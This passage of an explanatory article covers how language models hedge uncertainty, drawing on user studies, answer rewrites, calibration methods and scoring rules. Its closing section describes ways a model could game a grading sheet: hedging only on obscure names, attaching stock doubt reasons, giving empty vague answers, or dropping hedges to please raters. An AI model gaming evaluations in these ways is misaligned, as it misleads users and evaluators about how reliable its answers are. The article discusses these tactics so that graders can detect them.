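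The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking but didn't significantly change agreement. People who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for those who saw plain answers, and they followed fewer links. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. The diagram also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale.

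A single score for the whole answer lowered that confidence slightly, to 4.09, but did not significantly change agreement or checking. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups, with no significant differences.

The study can't isolate the effect of detail, because each display looked different and used a different estimate of uncertainty. The word shading, for example, used the probability of each word, which can be low because the model had several good ways to phrase a true statement. The researchers also didn't correct the estimates for overconfidence. More accurate estimates might have worked better, and so might hedges written in words. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the source test, because an answer can show exactly where it is uncertain and still leave readers no better at catching errors. Readers may even take a detailed display as a sign that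 they don't need to check.

### How readers interpret a missing hedge

Readers in these experiments tended to take a plain statement as a sign of knowledge, as van Elswyk would expect. In the puzzle study, people who saw the original messages thought the AI sounded very confident. On average, they rated its placements 77.6% likely to be right, but only 36% were.

One participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment turned to the links when the AI seemed unsure, and otherwise assumed that it was usually right. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels showing how confident an AI was. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others understood a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, or as the share of the answer that was accurate.

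It is less clear whether hedging some answers makes readers trust the unhedged ones more. With the model's own hedges, acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%. With hedges placed only on errors, acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%. Kim and colleagues also found signs of wider caution in one group. When the AI gave an unhedged wrong answer, people who saw first-person hedges on other answers got 43.6% of questions right, compared with 33.0% for the control group and 32.8% for people who saw impersonal hedges. These differences are too uncertain to settle the matter, but they suggest that hedges may have two opposing effects, making readers warier of the whole system and making unhedged answers look safer.

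The second effect is another reason to check for missing hedges as well as unnecessary ones.

### Learning what a hedge is worth

Readers could correct for bad hedging if experience taught them how much the hedges meant. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can do this under favourable conditions. They showed 200 people an AI's verdict on which colour of dots was most common, along with its confidence as a percentage. In each of 50 trials, participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The displays contained equal numbers of each colour, so only the confidence scores could help participants judge.

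When the AI was overconfident, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. They did almost exactly as well with an underconfident AI. When the researchers reversed the confidence scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. The scores were also far more informative than most models' hedges, since someone who used them perfectly could have been right 97% of the time.

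Such learning appears to depend on finding out whether the AI was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer after each conversation adjusted how much they relied on an assistant. The researchers then recruited 144 psychology students for a version without that feedback, and the students' reliance did not change systematically with repeated exposure to an assistant.

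In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues also found that confidence labels and source information had a small effect on how people perceived a chatbot's answer. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

Many everyday users never find out whether an answer was right. The woman who orders the plaque may hear about a wrong date only if a visitor complains. So developers can't rely on readers to learn that one model's "probably" means 95% and another's means 55%. A hedge has to make sense to someone who has never checked the model's answers.

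## Rewriting a defensive answer, and scoring answers so that useful hedges win

An editor can repair part of a defensively vague answer from its text alone, but needs the model for the rest. Suppose someone writing a visitors' leaflet asks who designed the clock tower in the earlier invented example, and when it was built. The model replies:

> Historical records can be incomplete, and sources may differ on questions like this. That said, the clock tower probably dates from the late nineteenth century, and it was possibly the work of an architect active in the region at the time. As an AI, I can make mistakes, so please verify important information before relying on it.

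### Five repairs in order

The editor starts by finding the claims and moving them to the front:

> The clock tower probably dates from the late nineteenth century, and an architect active in the region possibly designed it. Historical records can be incomplete, and sources may differ on questions like this. As an AI, I can make mistakes, so please verify important information before relying on it.

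The new order shows how little the answer contains. The leaflet writer already assumed that some architect designed the tower.

Next, the editor deletes cautions that would appear whatever the answer. The sentence about AI mistakes would fit any answer, and the one about incomplete records would fit any answer about history. "Sources may differ" could reflect a real dispute, so the editor asks the model which sources it means. If it can't name any, the phrase goes too:

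> The clock tower probably dates from the late nineteenth century, and an architect active in the region possibly designed it.

The editor keeps "probably" and "possibly" for now. Deleting them would make the claims firmer, and the editor doesn't yet know whether the model's confidence justifies that.

To attach the remaining doubt to the right part, the editor has to ask the model again. In the earlier example, eight of ten fresh replies named John Hale as the architect and none named anyone else, but the dates ranged from 1887, the most common, to 1891. The doubt therefore concerns only the date:

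> John Hale designed the clock tower, which probably dates from 1887.

Naming the source of the doubt takes more questions. Suppose the editor asks when construction began, and all ten replies give 1887. When the editor asks when it finished, five give 1889 and five give 1891. Part of the disagreement came from the word "built", which could refer to either date, and the rest comes from a gap in the model's knowledge:

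> John Hale designed the clock tower. Construction began in 1887, but I don't know whether it finished in 1889 or 1891.

Finally, the editor adds what would settle the doubt and what to do in the meantime:

> John Hale designed the clock tower. Construction began in 1887, but I don't know whether it finished in 1889 or 1891. A local newspaper from those years may have reported the opening. If you can't check, you could write "begun in 1887" in the leaflet.

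This is shorter than the original answer and far more useful. But the editor couldn't have written it from the original text:

| Repair | What the editor needs |
|---|---|
| Find the claims | The text |
| Delete standing cautions | The text, and sometimes a follow-up question |
| Attach doubt to the right part | Repeated replies to the question |
| Name the source of the doubt | Repeated replies to more exact questions |
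| Suggest a next step | The reader's purpose, and some idea of where records are kept |

An editor who can't question the model should stop after deleting the standing cautions. Removing "probably" because it sounds weak, or adding a plausible year, would replace defensive vagueness with false confidence. Even if the model names Hale in every reply, that doesn't prove Hale was the architect, since the model may have learned the wrong name.

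### Repairing long answers claim by claim

Software can make similar repairs to long answers. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, describe a method with five steps:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into single claims.
2. It gives each claim a confidence score.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and scores those too.
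4. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there isn't one.
5. It joins the remaining claims into a new answer.

They illustrate the idea with Bard, an early Google chatbot. In February 2023 Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had done so long before, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. The claim would have been true if Bard had written only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets, whereas adding "probably" to the original would have left it false.

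A method like this could avoid errors by writing nothing but truisms, so the researchers also measured how much information each claim contains. For claims about people, the formula is:

information = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) ÷ log(number of all people)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, while "is a person" scores 0.

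The researchers compared their method with deleting doubtful claims, across five models and a range of thresholds. When both approaches kept the same amount of information, the less specific rewrites contained fewer errors. They reduced the error measure by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for questions on other subjects. The method depends on good confidence scores, though, because a false claim with a high score stays in the answer.

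The choice of threshold also matters. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several policies on 11,705 claims written by GPT-5.4. A claim that the evidence supported earned 1 point in its original form or 0.6 in a less specific form. An unsupported claim lost 1 point, and an omitted claim scored 0.

| Policy | Kept claims with support | Average score |
|---|---|---|
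| Keep every claim | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Accept or reject whole answers | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Keep, weaken or delete, with fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Keep, weaken or delete, with tuned thresholds | 98.7% | 0.913 |

The fixed thresholds gave the fewest unsupported claims but scored barely better than leaving the answers alone, because they also removed a lot of detail that the evidence supported. Tuning the thresholds on other questions corrected this. The advantage over deleting doubtful claims was small, and it depends partly on giving a less specific claim 0.6 points.

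### A hedged year or a firm range

Before splitting the question about the clock tower, the editor could have written "probably 1887" or "between 1887 and 1891". All ten replies fit the range.

Ellinger and Groh offer one way to compare these answers. A correct answer gets its score on their information scale, a wrong one loses 1 point, and no answer scores 0. A correct year scores 0.54, and by the same formula a correct five-year range scores 0.41. If the model's 60% confidence in 1887 is accurate, giving that year scores 0.6 × 0.54 − 0.4 × 1, or about −0.08, on average. The range scores 0.41 if it is certain to be right. In that case, the year is the better choice only when its chance of being right is above about 92%.

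"Probably 1887" gets the same score as "1887" on this scale because the scale ignores hedges, but a reader who understands "probably" should lose less if the year is wrong. The range is better for a reader who will print the answer unchecked, while the hedged year is better for one who plans to check it, since she will know which year's newspapers to open first. Often the model can give both, as in "between 1887 and 1891, most likely 1887".

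When the answer is a name, a less specific answer may not be useful. If a model is uncertain between two architects, the two may have only their profession in common. It would be better to give both names, or one with a hedge.

Ellinger and Groh also trained four models to give only as much detail as their repeated replies supported. Before training, Ministral 3 3B got 38% of dates right, but cutting its answers to the year raised this to 75%, so many of its wrong dates had the right year. Training raised its average score on dates from −0.24 to 0.30, compared with 0.15 for always cutting to the year. Gemma 4 31B scored lower after training (0.16) than when its dates were always cut to the year (0.30).

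Training a model to be less specific may also make it too willing to answer. The researchers compared Gemma's answers to new kinds of question before and after training, and the original answer was better in 1,103 cases. In 916 of these, the original model had declined to answer and the trained one had given a wrong answer.

### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme place hedging and abstaining on a single scale. They treat a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "The tower dates from between 1887 and 1891" is true in more worlds than "the tower dates from 1887", and "I don't know" rules out none. On this view a hedge is a partial abstention, because someone who says "possibly 1887" is confident only that the truth lies in some larger set that includes 1887. A model can replace the hedge with a firm claim that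 describes the larger set.

Their example is a model that answers Los Angeles, New York and Chicago when asked repeatedly for the largest city in the United States. "Possibly Los Angeles" would hedge a wrong answer. "A coastal city" covers both Los Angeles and New York, and is true because New York has the largest population.

The method works like this:

1. Ask the model the same question 100 times and group the answers by meaning.
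2. Start with the most common answer and add the groups most similar to it, forming larger and larger sets. If the most common answer for Brexit is 2020, for instance, 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
3. Have another model write a claim for each set that fits every answer in it and none of the others.
4. Use questions with known answers to decide how many of the 100 answers a set must cover.

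The fourth step provides the guarantee. Suppose a developer will tolerate an error rate of 30% and wants 95% assurance of staying within it. For each possible level of coverage, the developer runs a statistical test of whether the error rate could still be above 30%, and uses only levels that pass. The developer then has 95% assurance that, averaged over many new questions of the same kind, at most 30% of claims will be false. The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular answer, and it may fail if the new questions are different.

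Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B, a small, older model, on two sets of factual questions. The results stayed within the guarantee. On SimpleQA, the harder set, the method produced a much larger share of acceptable answers than a version that abstained when its answers varied. The small model also beat GPT-4o, which gets 38% of these questions right, but it did so by giving less specific answers.

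One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model's first answer, Kiev, was wrong, and so was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". Dropping "central or eastern" made the answer correct but too vague to identify the city.

This example shows the guarantee's main weakness, which is that it limits false claims but not empty ones. Under the marking instructions, any statement consistent with the right answer counts as correct, including "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers measured information separately and found that it fell steadily as the sets grew. When they simply told the model to be less specific, it often produced answers with little information. Their method therefore seems to control the loss of detail better, but the guarantee doesn't require an answer to be useful.

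Replacing a hedge with a broader answer also hides the model's best guess, as when "possibly Los Angeles" becomes "a coastal city". A reader who plans to check the answer would often prefer to know the best guess.

### A test for evasion

A less specific answer can be honest or evasive. To tell which, it helps to ask whether the answer rules out anything the reader thought possible, and whether the model could have given more information.

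| | The model had more to offer | The model had nothing more to offer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer rules something out** | Evasive: "the late nineteenth century", when every reply fits 1887 to 1891 | Useful: "between 1887 and 1891" |
| **The answer rules nothing out** | Evasive: "an architect designed it", when eight of ten replies name Hale | An "I don't know" in disguise: "a positive integer" |

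The last example is real output from a small model that Jiang and colleagues trained to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. Given the claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals, the model wrote at the highest confidence level that the number was "a positive integer". If the model had no better information, "I don't know" would have been clearer.

Whether an answer rules anything out depends on what the reader already knows. Ellinger and Groh's scale starts from a span of 1,000 years, so "the late nineteenth century" would score 0.27 if it means the last 30 years of the century. But a leaflet writer who already knew the tower was late Victorian would learn nothing from that answer.

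A grader can check whether the model could have said more by asking the question again in 10 or 20 new conversations. A quicker check is to ask for a single best guess in several new conversations. If the model keeps giving the same year, it could have included that year in its answer, with a hedge if necessary. Grice's traveller passes both parts of the test because "Somewhere in the South of France" rules out the north and he knows nothing more exact.

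### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

A developer who wants a model to give better answers needs a scoring system that gives them higher scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual system rewards guessing instead. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

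Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. The model that admits it doesn't know those 40 scores 60. The model that guesses ranks higher, with an average score of 70, even though it gives about 30 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine use right-or-wrong marking with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. They conclude that adding a few special tests for false statements won't be enough while the main tests reward guessing.

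Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The rule is the one Wang and colleagues used in their abstention tests, with the penalty set to match a chosen threshold.

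For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which appears to be a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) The expected scores are:

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |

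In the two-model example, the model that admits ignorance still scores 60, while the one that guesses now scores 70 − 30 × 3, or −20.

Stating the threshold in the question lets one model adjust its behaviour and do well at every threshold. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may be better suited to one penalty and a bold model to another. Kalai and colleagues accept that a penalty would ideally match the real harm of an error, but they think this is impractical because the harm varies with the use and the user.

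### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon and others found that stating a threshold doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Training on varied thresholds had also failed until He, He and colleagues (2026) identified a reason in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. A common training method compares several replies to the same question by subtracting the average reward from each reply's reward, then dividing the result by the spread of the rewards.

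Suppose two of four replies are wrong and the other two abstain. With a penalty of 3, the rewards are −3, −3, 0 and 0, which become −1, −1, 1 and 1. A penalty of 9 produces the same numbers. The division removes the size of the penalty, so the model can't learn how serious an error is.

He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where very large penalties could make training unstable. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a small Qwen3 model abstained rose from 19% to about 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%.

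The model had clearly learned to respond to the threshold, but 81% is well short of 90%. It did worst on a set of obscure factual questions, where it got fewer than 5% right when it had to answer them all. Its accuracy on that set averaged 38 percentage points below the stated threshold. Training a model to respect a threshold doesn't give it a good estimate of whether an obscure fact is right.

### Scoring the wording of a hedge

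The threshold rule scores the decision to answer, not the wording. "1887", "probably 1887" and "possibly 1887" all earn 1 point if the year is right and lose 3 if it is wrong. If the threshold is 75% and the model is 60% confident in the year, it should write "I don't know" under this rule, even though it could have given the reader a range or a hedged guess.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. They list hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty, and note that their three categories ignore the size of errors. They also suggest that a model should give the most useful response that meets the stated confidence level. This would favour a range over "I don't know", but only if the scoring gives credit for ranges.

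An evaluator can score hedges with the Brier score, after giving each wording a probability, such as 100% for a flat statement and 70% for "probably". A wrong flat answer then costs 1, a wrong "probably" costs 0.49 and a right "probably" costs 0.09. The average costs are:

| Chance of being right | Flat statement | "Probably" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.11 |

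A hedged answer scores higher than a flat statement when the model is unsure, and lower when the model is nearly certain. Hedging only when unsure therefore scores better than hedging everything or nothing.

Readers interpret hedges differently, so any figure assigned to "probably" is approximate. The score also doesn't measure how much information an answer contains, so an answer like "an architect designed it" loses no points for vagueness. The evaluator should therefore score information separately, using a scale like Ellinger and Groh's.

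### A grading sheet

The four tests and the test for evasion can fit on one sheet:

| Line | What the grader records | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the answer rules out anything this reader thought possible | One answer |
| Stated source | Whether the reader can see what is in doubt, or why | One answer |
| Decision | Whether the hedge could change this reader's choice | One answer, and the reader's options and costs |
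| Unused detail | Whether the model had more to offer | One question, asked 10 to 20 times |
| Checked source | Whether the hedge disappears when the grader supplies the missing fact | One question, asked about 20 times with the fact and 20 times without |
| Absence | How often the model hedges confident claims, and how often it hedges unsure ones | Many questions, each asked repeatedly |
| Error | How often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong, and how many questions get an answer | Many questions and an answer key |

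The original answer about the clock tower fails the lines for stated source and unused detail, and the rewritten answer passes both. A grader can't score either answer on the error line from that answer alone. Any score on the decision line is provisional, because a grader with one answer can see that a hedge might send the reader to the archive but needs error rates to judge whether she should go.

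The stated-source line is easy to apply, and most answers to incomplete questions in the study by Sadi and colleagues would fail it.

Graders should report the lines separately. If they added them up, a model could make up for uninformative hedges with plausible explanations and helpful-looking advice.

### How a model could game the sheet

A model can pass the error line by hedging only on rare names, a shortcut that Yona and colleagues warn about. Suppose it gets 50 of 100 questions about obscure people wrong, and 10 of 100 about famous people. If it hedges every answer about an obscure person and no others, half of its hedged answers are wrong, compared with a tenth of its unhedged answers. The likelihood ratio is 2.3, slightly better than in the study by Sadi and colleagues. But a reader who asks only about obscure people gets the same hedge on every answer. Evaluators can detect the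 shortcut by comparing error rates within each group, or by testing obscure names on which the model's replies all agree.

A model can game the stated-source line in a different way. If graders reward any reason for doubt, it can learn to write "records from this period conflict" under every date. Graders can discourage this by checking a random sample of its reasons and, if many fail, giving it no credit for stated sources. They can't test a claim about conflicting records by supplying a missing fact, so they have to ask which records conflict and read them.

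A model could also avoid errors by giving only the vaguest answers. Ellinger and Groh compared answers in pairs, ranking correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors. If both answers were correct, the more detailed one won. Generic answers such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model tested, both before and after training. The preference rule rewarded avoiding errors even when an answer contained almost no information. The content and unused-detail lines are meant to catch such answers.

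Raters can create the opposite problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* argues that training moves models towards detailed fabrications when ratings reward confidence and fluency. It also notes that models used as judges often miss subtle errors in fluent answers. A model that dropped its hedges to please such raters would still score well on half of the absence line.

Developers can reduce this pressure by giving raters the correct answer before they judge the wording. A rater who knows that the tower opened in 1891 is likely to prefer "probably 1887" to "1887", and should prefer "between 1887 and 1891" to both. But raters who see only wrong answers would learn to favour hedges everywhere, so the sample also needs plenty of correct answers where the model was confident and a hedge would only have made the answer less useful.
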